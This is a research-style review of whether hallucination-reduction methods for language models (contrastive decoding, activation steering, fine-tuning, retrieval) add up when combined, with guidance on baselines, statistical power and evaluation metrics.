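Tian and colleagues conclude that the two approaches "may operate through complementary mechanisms", but add that they haven't tested combinations comprehensively. DoLa raised the score after fine-tuning in three of the four cases, which is some evidence that it still helps. The score reached the independence prediction in only one case, so the evidence that DoLa's gain adds in full is weak. The combination may matter less now, since DoLa does little for most newer models.

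The same paper applies factuality fine-tuning to Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Factuality fine-tuning raised the chat model's biography score from 74.8 to 83.1 percent and its medical score from 63.6 to 68.2 percent, and Tian and colleagues say that the two kinds of training can be "composed". However, the version without RLHF reached 89.5 and 78.3 percent after factuality fine-tuning, so the combination was less accurate than factuality fine-tuning alone. The medical result is especially clear, because both versions started at almost the same score and the chat model gained only a third as much. On biographies, the chat model gave 3 more correct facts and 2 more false ones than the other version, so some users might prefer its longer answers.

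### Steering with worked examples

Li and colleagues combined few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, with inference-time intervention (ITI) on LLaMA-7B. They used 5 percent of TruthfulQA's questions, about 40, for both methods. They call the choice of prompt "orthogonal" to steering, and a developer can choose each separately, but the gains overlap heavily in their results.

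Two later papers repeated this test and added their own steering methods. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) changed two parts of ITI. It trained several probes for each attention head, with nearly perpendicular directions, and steered along a weighted sum of them. It also trained the probes on states from random points in an answer, whereas ITI uses only the last token. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) grouped the questions by the direction that separated their true answers from their false ones, and trained separate probes for each group. Its method, ACT, steers more strongly when a probe scores the current state as less truthful.

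The table gives true-and-informative scores in percent. The baselines differ partly because OpenAI had retired the original judge model before the ACT experiments.

| Steering method and experiment | Plain | Steering | Examples | Both | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, original experiment | 30.5 | 43.5 | 49.5 | 51.4 | 58.9 |
| ITI, Truth Forest experiment | 32.4 | 40.2 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 52.1 |
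| ITI, ACT experiment | 23.0 | 28.6 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| Truth Forest | 32.4 | 41.5 | 45.9 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| ACT | 23.0 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 46.6 | 52.2 |

ITI gained 13.0, 7.8 and 5.6 points alone, but only 1.9, 2.3 and −0.1 when added to worked examples, so most of its benefit disappeared in all three experiments. In the formula for methods that fix some of the same errors, these results correspond to a correlation between about 0.6 and 1, where 1 means that the second method contributes nothing. In the original experiment, ITI added nothing to the multiple-choice score beyond what the examples had gained.

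One likely reason is that both methods draw on the same test. The examples show the model what counts as a good answer on TruthfulQA, including when to reject a false premise, and ITI's directions come from true and false answers to the same kind of question. If both methods mainly make the model more literal, they could correct many of the same errors. None of the three papers compares the individual answers that each method corrected, which would be needed to check this.

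Truth Forest is the exception, gaining 9.1 points alone and 11.6 when added to the examples. The combination therefore scored higher than even the 55.0 percent predicted by adding the gains. It exceeded the independence prediction by about 4 points, which is not much more than the noise in a comparison of four scores on 817 questions, and the method's inventors reported the result themselves. Still, ITI showed the usual overlap in the same experiment, so an unusually favourable set of examples can't easily explain the result.

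ACT falls between these cases. It added 7.1 points on top of the examples, less than half of its gain alone. Wang and colleagues say that they "confirmed the orthogonality" of the two methods, but their four scores support only the weaker claim that ACT still helped, since the combination scored more than 5 points below the independence prediction.

### ACT from 7 to 65 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues report that steering alone doesn't work well on models larger than 7B, because these models more often reply that they have no comment. They suggest that worked examples reduce this problem, and they tested ACT with examples on four sizes of LLaMA. The table shows scores in percent without and with ACT. Every prompt included examples.

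| Model | True | True and informative | Gain in the joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.2 → 54.2 | 39.5 → 46.6 | 7.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.3 → 67.0 | 43.4 → 46.0 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 52.0 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 49.6 | 6.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 58.1 → 72.3 | 48.8 → 50.4 | 1.6 |

The truth score rose by 11 to 16 points at every size. ACT cut false answers by 19 percent at 7B and 34 percent at 65B, so its effect on false statements was no weaker on the largest model. The benefit on the joint score was much smaller at 13B and 65B. The informative share, which is the joint score divided by the truth score, fell from 84 to 70 percent at 65B, so the extra true answers there probably included many that gave little information.

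The results also don't show how much the examples helped ACT to scale. For models above 7B, the paper omits two of the four scores, those for steering alone and for the plain model without examples. ACT clearly adds something to a prompt with examples at larger sizes, but we don't know whether it adds more than it would without them.

### Steering models with instruction tuning

Chen et al. and Wang et al. also call their methods orthogonal to instruction tuning, because steering improved both tuned and untuned models. The four scores here come from an untuned model and its tuned version, each with and without steering. The table compares the independence prediction with the measured true-and-informative score, and includes the original ITI results.

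| Tuned model | ITI, predicted / measured | Truth Forest, predicted / measured | ACT, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.0 / 65.1 | 58.1 / 70.5 | 51.3 / 44.5 |
| Vicuna | 59.7 / 74.0 | 68.5 / 78.8 | 59.9 / 52.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat | not tested | 70.9 / 76.7 | 53.8 / 65.5 |

The combination did better than predicted in six of the eight cases, sometimes by a wide margin. The opposite happened with ITI and worked examples. Instruction tuning may teach a model to respond in a way that steering can then make more truthful, whereas worked examples seem to produce some of the same improvement as steering.

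The strength of the steering could also explain the excess. Truth Forest changed Alpaca's next-token predictions on ordinary text ten times as much as LLaMA's, by the same measure that showed ITI acting more strongly on tuned models. Truth Forest was therefore effectively stronger on Alpaca, and the independence prediction doesn't account for this difference in strength. But ACT also changed Alpaca and Vicuna more than LLaMA, and its combinations with them scored about 7 points below the prediction, so strength can't be the whole explanation.

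Examples from Truth Forest suggest that steering Llama 2 Chat often reduces hallucinations by making the model abstain. One group of TruthfulQA questions describes an obscure person who shares a first name with a celebrity. Steering turned 14 of the model's 23 answers to these questions from false to true, and 11 of the new answers were "I have no comment". Adding a separate abstention method would therefore probably gain less on these questions.

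### Several steering directions at once

Combining steering directions within one method is a simpler kind of stacking. Chen and colleagues varied the number of perpendicular directions that Truth Forest used on LLaMA-7B. The last column measures how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary text.

| Directions | True and informative | True | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
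| 1 | 37.2 | 43.1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 38.4 | 51.3 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 52.7 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 51.2 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 0.44 |

Going from one direction to three raised the joint score by 3.9 points, but almost all of that gain disappeared with six directions. The truth score rose by 8 points with the second direction and then barely changed. The effects of directions that are perpendicular inside the model clearly don't add up. Being orthogonal in this geometric sense doesn't show that two directions correct different errors. The same paper also uses "orthogonal" to describe methods that work together.

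Each added direction also changed the predictions more, so part of the early gain may come from stronger steering. A fairer comparison would increase the strength of the single direction until it changed the predictions equally. The paper offers only an indirect comparison. A version of Truth Forest that steered along one direction, from the average false state to the average true one, scored 63.2 percent, compared with 50.2 percent for the version with perpendicular directions. This shows that a high score doesn't require several directions. It doesn't show that one direction is better at equal strength, because the single-direction version also changed the model's predictions more, by 0.36 against 0.05.

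ACT gained more from using several directions. At a fixed steering strength, replacing ITI's single direction with one for each group of questions raised the joint score from 27.6 to 40.4 percent. ACT also adds several directions together, but it derives each from a different group of questions. The grouping may matter more than the number of directions, though the difference could also come from how strongly each method steers the model.

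### Retrieval with further training

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested one way of combining retrieval with training and found that it often did harm. In principle, the two seem likely to combine well, since retrieval supplies text and training changes how the model answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that they "address complementary weaknesses".

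The test had 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 drafted the questions from Wikipedia passages, and people checked them. The fine-tuning continued ordinary next-word training on the Wikipedia text to store new facts in the models. In the version shown here, the training text included ten paraphrases of each passage. Scores are percentages of right answers.

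| Model | Plain | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 | 90.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 | 90.1 |

Each method helped all three models on its own, but adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered every score by 4.5 to 6.5 points. With 910 questions, these losses are too large to be due to chance. Without the paraphrases, the results were worse. Llama 2 fell from 35.3 to 21.9 percent after fine-tuning, and adding retrieval raised it only to 32.6 percent, slightly below its original score.

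A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning taught the models some of the same facts that retrieval supplied, but made them worse at reading a passage or choosing an option. Without retrieval, the new facts outweighed that damage, but with retrieval the facts were already in the prompt, so fine-tuning only made the models worse.

The effect was similar but weaker on older knowledge. Ovadia and colleagues tested the same three models on five school and college subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, with and without worked examples, for a total of 30 comparisons. Retrieval alone raised the score in all 30. Fine-tuning alone raised it in 22, but adding fine-tuning to retrieval raised it in only 8 and lowered it in 17. Many of the differences are small, so the counts are more informative than any single comparison.

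*Investigating the performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and fine-tuning* (2024) also reports that connecting a fine-tuned model to retrieval can lower performance, based on tests of four older models, including LLaMA and Llama 2. It mostly measured how closely an answer's wording resembled a reference, which is a poor guide to whether the answer was true.

These failures involve training meant to store facts. A model can instead learn to use retrieved passages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes one such method, RAFT, in which each training question comes with one relevant document and several irrelevant ones. The model learns to reason towards the answer while quoting the relevant document. This training should help most when passages are present, so its gain could easily be larger with retrieval than without it. The guide gives no measurements to confirm this.

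TruthRL, the training method that rewards abstention, comes closer to testing this idea. Wei and colleagues report Llama-3.1-8B's average results on four question-answering tests for all four combinations.

| Version | Right | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.1 | 53.1 |
| Retrieval | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 |
| Both | 44.4 | 18.8 |

If the two methods acted independently, the rate of false answers would be 20.9 percent, close to the measured 18.8. Retrieval did little to reduce false answers with or without TruthRL, so TruthRL accounts for nearly all of the improvement. But retrieval raised the share of right answers by 5.6 points for the plain model and by 13.4 for the one with TruthRL, possibly because a model trained to use passages and decline when they are inadequate gets more out of them. The two methods therefore combined well here, but most of the benefit would not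 show up in a score that counts only false answers.

Retrieval systems also contain a second model that finds the passages, and developers can train that one too. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compared training the two models separately, together, and in two phases. All the strategies improved the answers about equally, though they required very different amounts of computing. The order of training therefore seems unimportant for accuracy, but we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from training each model.

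### What an ablation table leaves out

Papers that introduce a system with several parts usually include an ablation table, which shows the score after removing each part in turn. If the score falls, the part was still helping on top of the others. The table can't show whether the part helps as much as it would on its own, because it doesn't measure the part's gain without the others.

In an invented example, a system with two methods has a 10 percent error rate, and removing either method raises it to 20 percent. Both methods contribute, but whether their gains add up depends on the model's error rate with neither method, which the ablation leaves out.

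| Plain model's error rate | Independence prediction for both | Measured result of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | Better than predicted |
| 40% | 10% | As predicted |
| 80% | 5% | Worse than predicted |

The problem grows with the number of methods. Three methods have eight possible combinations, but a table that lists the full system and then removes one method at a time covers only four of them. Even if the table adds the plain model's score, it still lacks scores for each method used alone. Readers can't calculate those scores from the others, because two of the methods may fix the same errors.

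Tables that add methods one by one have another weakness, since a method's apparent contribution depends on when it is added. On Llama-1 biographies, DoLa and fine-tuning together reach 86.4 percent. Adding DoLa first would show a gain of 18.6 points from DoLa and 11.0 from fine-tuning, while adding fine-tuning first would show 24.4 points from fine-tuning and 5.2 from DoLa.

There is sometimes a good reason for a missing score. *RAG Foundry* (2024) lists tests of an unmodified model, retrieval, retrieval with chain-of-thought prompting, and both retrieval setups with fine-tuning. It doesn't list a fine-tuned model without retrieval, which makes sense because the training teaches the model to use retrieved passages. These tests can show whether training improves a retrieval system, but not whether retrieval and training increase each other's gains.

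Truth Forest and ACT report fuller ablations. The baseline for Truth Forest is ITI steering with a single probe direction and the last token, which scored 34.1 percent. Using several perpendicular directions raised the score to 36.7, using states from random points in the answer raised it to 49.7, and doing both raised it to 50.2. The extra directions added 2.6 points alone but only 0.5 when combined with random points, so the random points account for nearly all of the improvement.

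ACT's baseline score was 27.6 percent. Adjusting the strength raised it to 29.7, using several directions raised it to 40.4, and doing both raised it to 42.3. That is close to both the independence prediction of 42.1 and the 42.5 expected if the gains add. But adjusting the strength alone gained only about 2 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7, so substantial overlap would have been hard to detect.

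### When one method damages what another needs

Two methods can also interfere because one harms an ability that the overall score doesn't measure. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with separate questions for four kinds of failure. The model may have stored a wrong or outdated fact, lack the fact, reason badly from facts it has, or ignore an explicit instruction. The paper calls all four hallucinations, although a wrong calculation or a missed length limit wouldn't always count as one in this report.

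The experiment compared the pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version and with a version trained on worked solutions to school math problems. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Kind of error | Pretrained-only | Instruction-tuned | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stored facts | 43.2 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Missing facts | 12.0 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Instructions | 35.3 | 33.8 | 61.9 |
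| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

Training on mathematics reduced reasoning errors by 6 points but raised each other type of error by 18 to 27 points. On a test that contained only mathematics, the training would look successful. If researchers then added retrieval, they might find that it mostly corrected the new factual errors. They might conclude that the two methods worked well together, even if using retrieval on the original model would have given better results.

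Wu and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off between kinds of error, but their evidence is too narrow to support that. The experiment used one 8B model and one narrow set of training problems, so the damage may come from overtraining on a single format. They also say that instruction tuning made reasoning somewhat worse, but the rise of 0.2 points is one question out of 559. Because they tested each method separately, the results show how interference could arise but don't measure the effect of combining methods.

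Editing a model's internal states can weaken its safety training in a similar way. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, applied ITI and TruthX, which both make such edits, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA but less likely to refuse harmful requests. This is also a kind of stacking, because the developers had already trained the model to refuse such requests, and the edits partly undid that training.

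Mahmoud and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads that influence both false answers and refusals. Changing those heads to reduce false answers also weakened refusals. The size of the effect depended on how strongly the model was steered. In a related test with a single direction, mild steering changed both truthfulness and refusals only slightly. Si and colleagues found that ROSE lowered a 70B model's refusal rate along with its errors on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to steering or to small models.

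The experiments that combine DoLa, worked examples and retrieval measure only truth or accuracy, so they would not detect weaker refusals. Two methods that each weaken refusals a little might weaken them more together, even if their gains in truthfulness overlap. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method that identifies the internal features linked to refusal and leaves them unchanged. In their tests it preserved refusals without making the model worse at its tasks, but they designed it for further training, and it wouldn't by itself make ITI or TruthX safe to add.

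## How to control for baseline strength in a comparison

Before language models were common, researchers who build search engines had the same two problems: improvements shrank or vanished on better systems, and many separate improvements produced little overall gain. Their experiments show what can go wrong when the starting system is weak.

### Weak baselines in search-engine research

Search researchers share test collections from TREC, a long-running evaluation programme. Each has documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) surveys a decade of published scores on several of these collections. Dozens of papers claimed improvements, often statistically significant, but scores hardly rose over time. Baselines were often worse than the median system in the original TREC evaluation, so a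 method could easily beat its baseline and still lose to an old system. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), a workshop paper on the same survey, reports that Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, outscored all but four of the results published on one collection since its release.

The stagnation may have been less complete than it looked. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, point out that the survey's graphs mixed short queries with long, detailed ones. When they compared only short queries, some collections showed regular improvements over the best TREC scores, although weak baselines were still common.

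Armstrong and colleagues had also switched standard techniques on and off within one search engine. The gains added up on average, but not in every combination. Kharazmi and colleagues applied the same idea to newer techniques and 101 starting systems. Most of the techniques reorder search results so that the top few cover several meanings of an ambiguous query. When one of them, IA-Select, used an exact list of meanings supplied by TREC, it significantly improved 18 of 19 weak systems, 29 of 42 medium ones and 3 of 10 strong ones. With a rougher list, it improved 5 of the weak systems and none of the strong ones, and made 6 of the strong ones significantly worse.

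The strong systems still had room to improve. When the researchers reordered the results using the relevance judgements, scores averaged 24 percent higher than with the techniques, for both weak and strong systems. But each system had only 50 test queries, so a small gain could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

Poor tuning explains part of the failure. Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues (2017), in *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research*, first repeated the earlier study's set-up and got similar results. Two of their three methods have a setting that balances relevance against variety, which the earlier study had fixed at one value for all systems. Tuning it for each system could double the share of strong systems that improved significantly. They conclude that gains can carry over to strong baselines, but that tuning matters more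 there. Similarly, a 70B language model needed stronger steering than an 8B one.

Lin (2018) complained about two neural-network papers whose models beat weak baselines but not a well-tuned older method. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested this complaint in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. On one collection, 36 of 109 papers used a baseline below the TREC median. They then added five neural models to the well-tuned method, and only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. DRMM raised average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents first) from 0.303 to 0.315, about half the gain in the original DRMM paper, where the score rose from 0.255 to 0.279. The other four models changed the score by less than 0.004. The study tested only one toolkit's versions of the models and trained them on little data.

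In search, a strong baseline is often strong because it already includes other techniques, so these experiments tested whether gains shrink and whether they add up at the same time. With language models, researchers can test the two separately by changing the base model in one experiment and adding a second method in another.

### The same set-up and the same tuning

Every condition in a comparison should use the same checkpoint (the exact saved version of a model), prompt format and judge. Differences in these can change scores more than the method does. Worked examples alone raised LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA score by 19 points, and a different judge prompt raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 24 points on identical answers.

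Researchers should also tune the plain model as much as the method. If they try 20 combinations of layer and steering strength, they should try 20 combinations of prompt and temperature for the plain model. They should choose the best setting for each on questions left out of the final test, because picking the best of many settings on the test itself produces a gain from noise. Suppose a useless method has 20 settings, each of which changes 15 percent of answers at random. On 817 questions, each setting's gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the best of the 20 would appear to gain about 2.5 points on average. Real settings tend to change the same answers, so the false gain is usually smaller.

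Retrieval baselines need tuning too. In an experiment with GPT-4 that Huang reviews, increasing the number of search results in the prompt from one to five raised accuracy by 9.2 points, while increasing it from ten to fifteen added only 2.0. If a new method is tested on a system that reads one result, it might improve accuracy no more than adding a few results would.

The comparison should include greedy decoding even if the method uses random sampling. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that greedy decoding and beam search, which also looks for the most probable text, generally produced fewer hallucinations than sampling. A gain over sampling may therefore only mean that the method made the output less random, as the tests of visual contrastive decoding showed.

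The placebo depends on the method. For steering, it could be a random direction, scaled to change the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as the real direction does. For contrastive decoding, it could be a constant shift in the token scores. For retrieval, it could be equally long passages about something else. For self-critique, it could be a request to rewrite the draft without criticising it. In Sun's study, this kind of rewriting did as well as full self-critique.

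### Equal coverage, content and cost

A method that makes a model decline more often will usually reduce false answers. Huang's review separates this effect from better answering with the formula

$$R_{\text{joint}} = C \times R_{\text{sel}},$$

where $C$ is coverage (the share of questions the model answers), $R_{\text{sel}}$ the error rate among those answers, and $R_{\text{joint}}$ the number of false answers as a share of all questions.

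Suppose a plain model answers all 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. With a mitigation method, it answers 70 and gets 14 wrong, so false answers fall by 16. But if the plain model had withheld its 30 least confident answers, it might have got 15 of the remaining 70 wrong. At equal coverage, the method would then prevent one false answer instead of 16. Removing refusals from the results is a poorer control, because the two models may decline different questions.

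For longer text, the equivalent is to check how much correct content survives. Huang describes a comparison of EFEC and RARR, two systems that edited the same drafts using the same evidence. On Natural Questions, EFEC raised the score for how well the evidence supported the text by 12.9 points, and RARR raised it by 8.0. However, RARR fully preserved the draft's intended meaning in 90 percent of cases, and EFEC in only 16 percent. Comparing the systems on the support score alone would have favoured EFEC, even though it changed the drafts' meaning more.

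Compute matters in a comparison because the plain model could also use more of it. Contrasting two full runs takes roughly twice the compute per token, and self-critique adds at least one more complete answer. The fair baseline is therefore a plain model that may reason briefly before answering or take a majority vote over several samples. Huang recommends reporting extra model calls and generated tokens, and counting preparation separately from everyday use. A steering direction, for example, takes little compute to apply but may require a compute-heavy search to find.

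### Base models that differ in one way

Comparing LLaMA-7B with a model from 2026 would vary size, tuning, stored facts and abstention at once. The next table lists narrower comparisons, though none fully isolates one property.

| Kind of strength | Models to compare | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Several sizes from one family, trained on the same text | Larger models also store more facts |
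| Instruction tuning | Pretrained-only and tuned versions of one model | The most suitable prompt format |
| Stored facts | Earlier and later checkpoints from one training run | General language ability |
| Abstention | One model before and after training to decline | Accuracy and style of answers |

Researchers should test the method on each model twice, once with the settings chosen for the weakest model and once with settings chosen for the model being tested. If the method helps a stronger model only with that model's own settings, the method still works but the weakest model's settings don't transfer. If it helps with neither, the problem is probably not the settings.

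For each model, the results should include the gain in points, the relative error reduction, the fixes (wrong answers made right), the harms (right answers made wrong), and how often the model declined to answer. The fixes and harms matter because the net gain alone can't show whether the method would hurt a better model.

To relate the gain to the baseline, researchers need to measure the baseline separately, because a baseline score that is low by chance makes the gain look large. They can split the questions at random, then measure the baseline on one half and the gain on the other. Running greedy decoding again on the same questions won't help, because it should give the same answers.

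This removes the false slope, but noise in the baseline still makes any real slope look flatter. For models that score around 60 percent, a baseline measured on half of TruthfulQA has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the models' true baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured slope is about 95 percent of the real one. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, it is about 41 percent. Choosing models with very different baselines therefore helps more than adding several similar ones.

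### Four scores for two methods

A claim about stacking needs error rates for the plain model ($e$), each method alone ($e_1$ and $e_2$) and both together ($e_{12}$). The interaction is the difference between the measured result for both and the result expected if neither method affected the other. On the scale of the independence prediction, it is

$$I = \ln\frac{e_{12}\,e}{e_1\,e_2}.$$

This equals zero when the prediction is exact and is positive when the combination leaves more errors than predicted.

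Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. If two methods each halve a 40 percent error rate, the predicted error rate with both is 0 percent when adding points, 10 percent when assuming independence and 8.6 percent when adding log-odds. A measured rate of 9 percent would be much worse than the first prediction, slightly better than the second and slightly worse than the third. Someone who chose the scale afterwards could report any of these conclusions.

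An estimate of the interaction also needs an interval. In the original experiment that combined worked examples with inference-time intervention on LLaMA-7B, the combination left 1.18 times as many errors as expected if the two methods acted independently, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.05 to 1.34. For Truth Forest, the ratio was 0.91, with an interval of about 0.80 to 1.03, so its apparent advantage could be due to chance. These intervals treat the four scores as separate samples of 817 questions. Question-level results would allow more accurate and probably narrower intervals.

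A clear interaction doesn't prove that two methods fix the same errors. If each has a fix rate of 30 percent and a harm rate of 5 percent, and the base model's error rate is 40 percent, the combination leaves about 5 percent more errors than the independence prediction, even without any overlap. Comparing which answers each method fixed would show any overlap directly.

### How many questions a comparison needs

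When both versions of a model answer the same questions, only the answers that change between right and wrong affect the gain. Each fix counts as +1, each harm as −1 and everything else as 0. If $c$ is the share of answers that change and $d$ the true gain, the number of questions needed is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,c}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, so it would detect a real gain of that size in four out of five experiments.

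In Sun's test on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, between 14 and 20 percent of answers changed, depending on the method. If 15 percent change, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.15 / 0.02^2$, or about 2,900 questions, to reliably detect a gain of 2 points. TruthfulQA has fewer than a third that many, so it can reliably detect only gains of about 3.8 points or more.

| Effect to detect | Questions needed |
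|---|---|
| 5-point gain | 470 |
| 2-point gain | 2,900 |
| 1-point gain | 11,800 |
| 2-point gain, with different questions for each version | 9,300 per version |
| 2-point interaction | 5,900 |
| 1-point interaction | 23,500 |

Detecting an interaction between two methods takes more questions than detecting one method's gain, because the interaction is the difference between two gains: the second method's gain with the first in use and its gain without it. If the noise in the two gains is unrelated, the difference has twice the variance of a single gain, so detecting an effect of the same size takes twice as many questions. The interaction may also be smaller than either gain. If a method gains 2 points alone but only 1 point when combined with another, the interaction is 1 point, and detecting it takes eight times as many questions as detecting the original gain. Fewer questions are needed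 if the method changes many of the same answers in both settings, because some of the noise then cancels.

The formula also shows that Sun's detection limit of 4.8 points can't hold for both 200 and 817 questions. With 200 questions, it would hold only if no more than 6 percent of answers changed, which is less than half the lowest share he counted.

PopQA is a larger test, with about 14,000 questions, enough to detect a 2-point interaction. However, it measures knowledge of obscure facts, so it can't replace TruthfulQA in a study of misconceptions. Combining several tests gives more questions, but the average could hide that a method helps on one test and hurts on another.

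### Disagreement between hallucination metrics

Adding test questions doesn't correct bias in the metric used to score the answers. Kulkarni and colleagues compared several kinds of automatic metric, including word overlap with a source, trained classifiers and GPT-4 as a judge, and found that most correlated only weakly with one another. GPT-4 averaged 0.74 on a scale where random guessing scores between 0.50 and 0.56 and perfect agreement with human labels scores 1. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three dialogue datasets but only 0.49 and 0.53 on two parts of HaluEval.

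Two other metrics labelled every response in two of the datasets a hallucination. They still appeared to agree well with the better metrics, because most of those responses were hallucinations. High agreement on an unbalanced test is therefore weak evidence that a metric works.

The choice of metric can determine which base model counts as stronger. When GPT-4 judged the answers, larger models consistently scored better. Several other metrics showed no clear trend with size, and scores on one that compares an answer's meaning with the source sometimes got worse. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores on that metric but high scores from GPT-4 and Critic. The study covers only dialogue and question answering, and newer judges may do better than GPT-4.

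A judge's mistakes can shrink a measured gain or create a false one. If the judge accepts 90 percent of true answers and rejects 80 percent of false ones, both with and without the method, the measured gain is $0.9 + 0.8 - 1 = 0.7$ times the real one. It is more serious if the method changes the style of the answers in a way that makes the judge more lenient. At a 40 percent error rate, accepting 25 percent of false answers instead of 20 would produce a measured gain of 2 points even if no answer became more accurate.

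A practical check is to have people read each pair of answers for which the judge's verdict changed, without knowing which answer came from the method. On TruthfulQA, this means about 120 pairs if 15 percent of verdicts change. People should also read a random sample of the remaining pairs, because the judge may have missed some real changes.

Even with a good judge, the scoring rule affects the measured gain. Huang reports that search results supplied through FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on a set of 500 questions by 47.0 points when every claim in the answer had to be right, but by 31.4 points when only the main answer had to be.

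### TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores

Multiple-choice scores don't need a judge, but they test which ready-made answer a model gives a higher probability, not what it would write. A method can therefore damage a model's writing without lowering these scores, as spectral editing did.

Answer length also affects the result. The usual score multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of one half, a five-token answer has a probability of about 3 percent and a ten-token answer about 0.1 percent. Without normalisation, the bias can instead favour longer answers, as Da Silva and colleagues found for DoLa.

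Papers define MC2 and MC3 differently, so a paper that uses these scores should state its definitions and normalisation. The wrong options also contain clues, so the paper should report how well a simple classifier does without seeing the questions. It also needs scores for written answers to show that the model hallucinates less when it writes.

### A checklist and a cheaper version

Sun ends his study with seven requirements for papers that claim a gain in truthfulness. They should report how much the training data overlaps with the test, use judges from more than one model family, and try at least two judge prompts on identical answers. A new method must beat simple changes to the temperature and to top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. Papers should also give separate results for answers of similar length and for answers that aren't refusals. Finally, they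 should use at least three random seeds and report confidence intervals from at least 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Each resample is a new set of questions drawn from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and the intervals show how much the gain varies across these sets.

The list covers measurement better than baseline strength. It omits a placebo, equal tuning of the plain model's prompt, equal compute, several base models and the four scores for stacking. A method could meet all seven requirements on one weak model, and readers still wouldn't know whether it helps a stronger one.

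The obvious objection to a longer list is that it takes too much computation. Testing two methods on four base models, with four combinations and two placebos per model, requires about 142,000 answers to 5,900 questions before any tuning. Closed models add fees, and many don't allow access to their internal states. Akcay and colleagues similarly worry that demanding strong baselines would slow down research on search, because those baselines may depend on private data or on resources that no longer exist.

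Testing on many weak baselines is an imperfect substitute for testing on a strong one. Kharazmi and colleagues found that it allowed some confidence only when a technique significantly improved at least three quarters of the weak systems. Even then, the most they could predict was that the technique wouldn't make a strong system worse. Cost is a weaker excuse for skipping strong baselines when the models are small and open. Sun, a self-described independent researcher, reports more than 120 experiments on five models.

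A minimum version could use two models from the same family with clearly different baselines. Each would answer about 2,900 questions in three conditions: a tuned prompt with greedy decoding, the method, and one placebo. That takes about 17,400 answers, roughly an eighth as many as the full design requires. The paper would report fixes, harms and abstentions with uncertainty intervals, state how much extra computation the method used, and publish the result for every question so others can test different explanations.

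This version can show whether a method still produces a gain of at least 2 points on the stronger of the two models. It can't show which kind of strength caused any difference between them. Testing whether the gains from two methods add up would require two more conditions for each model, the second method alone and both together. With 2,900 questions, that test would reliably detect only interactions of about 3 points or more.
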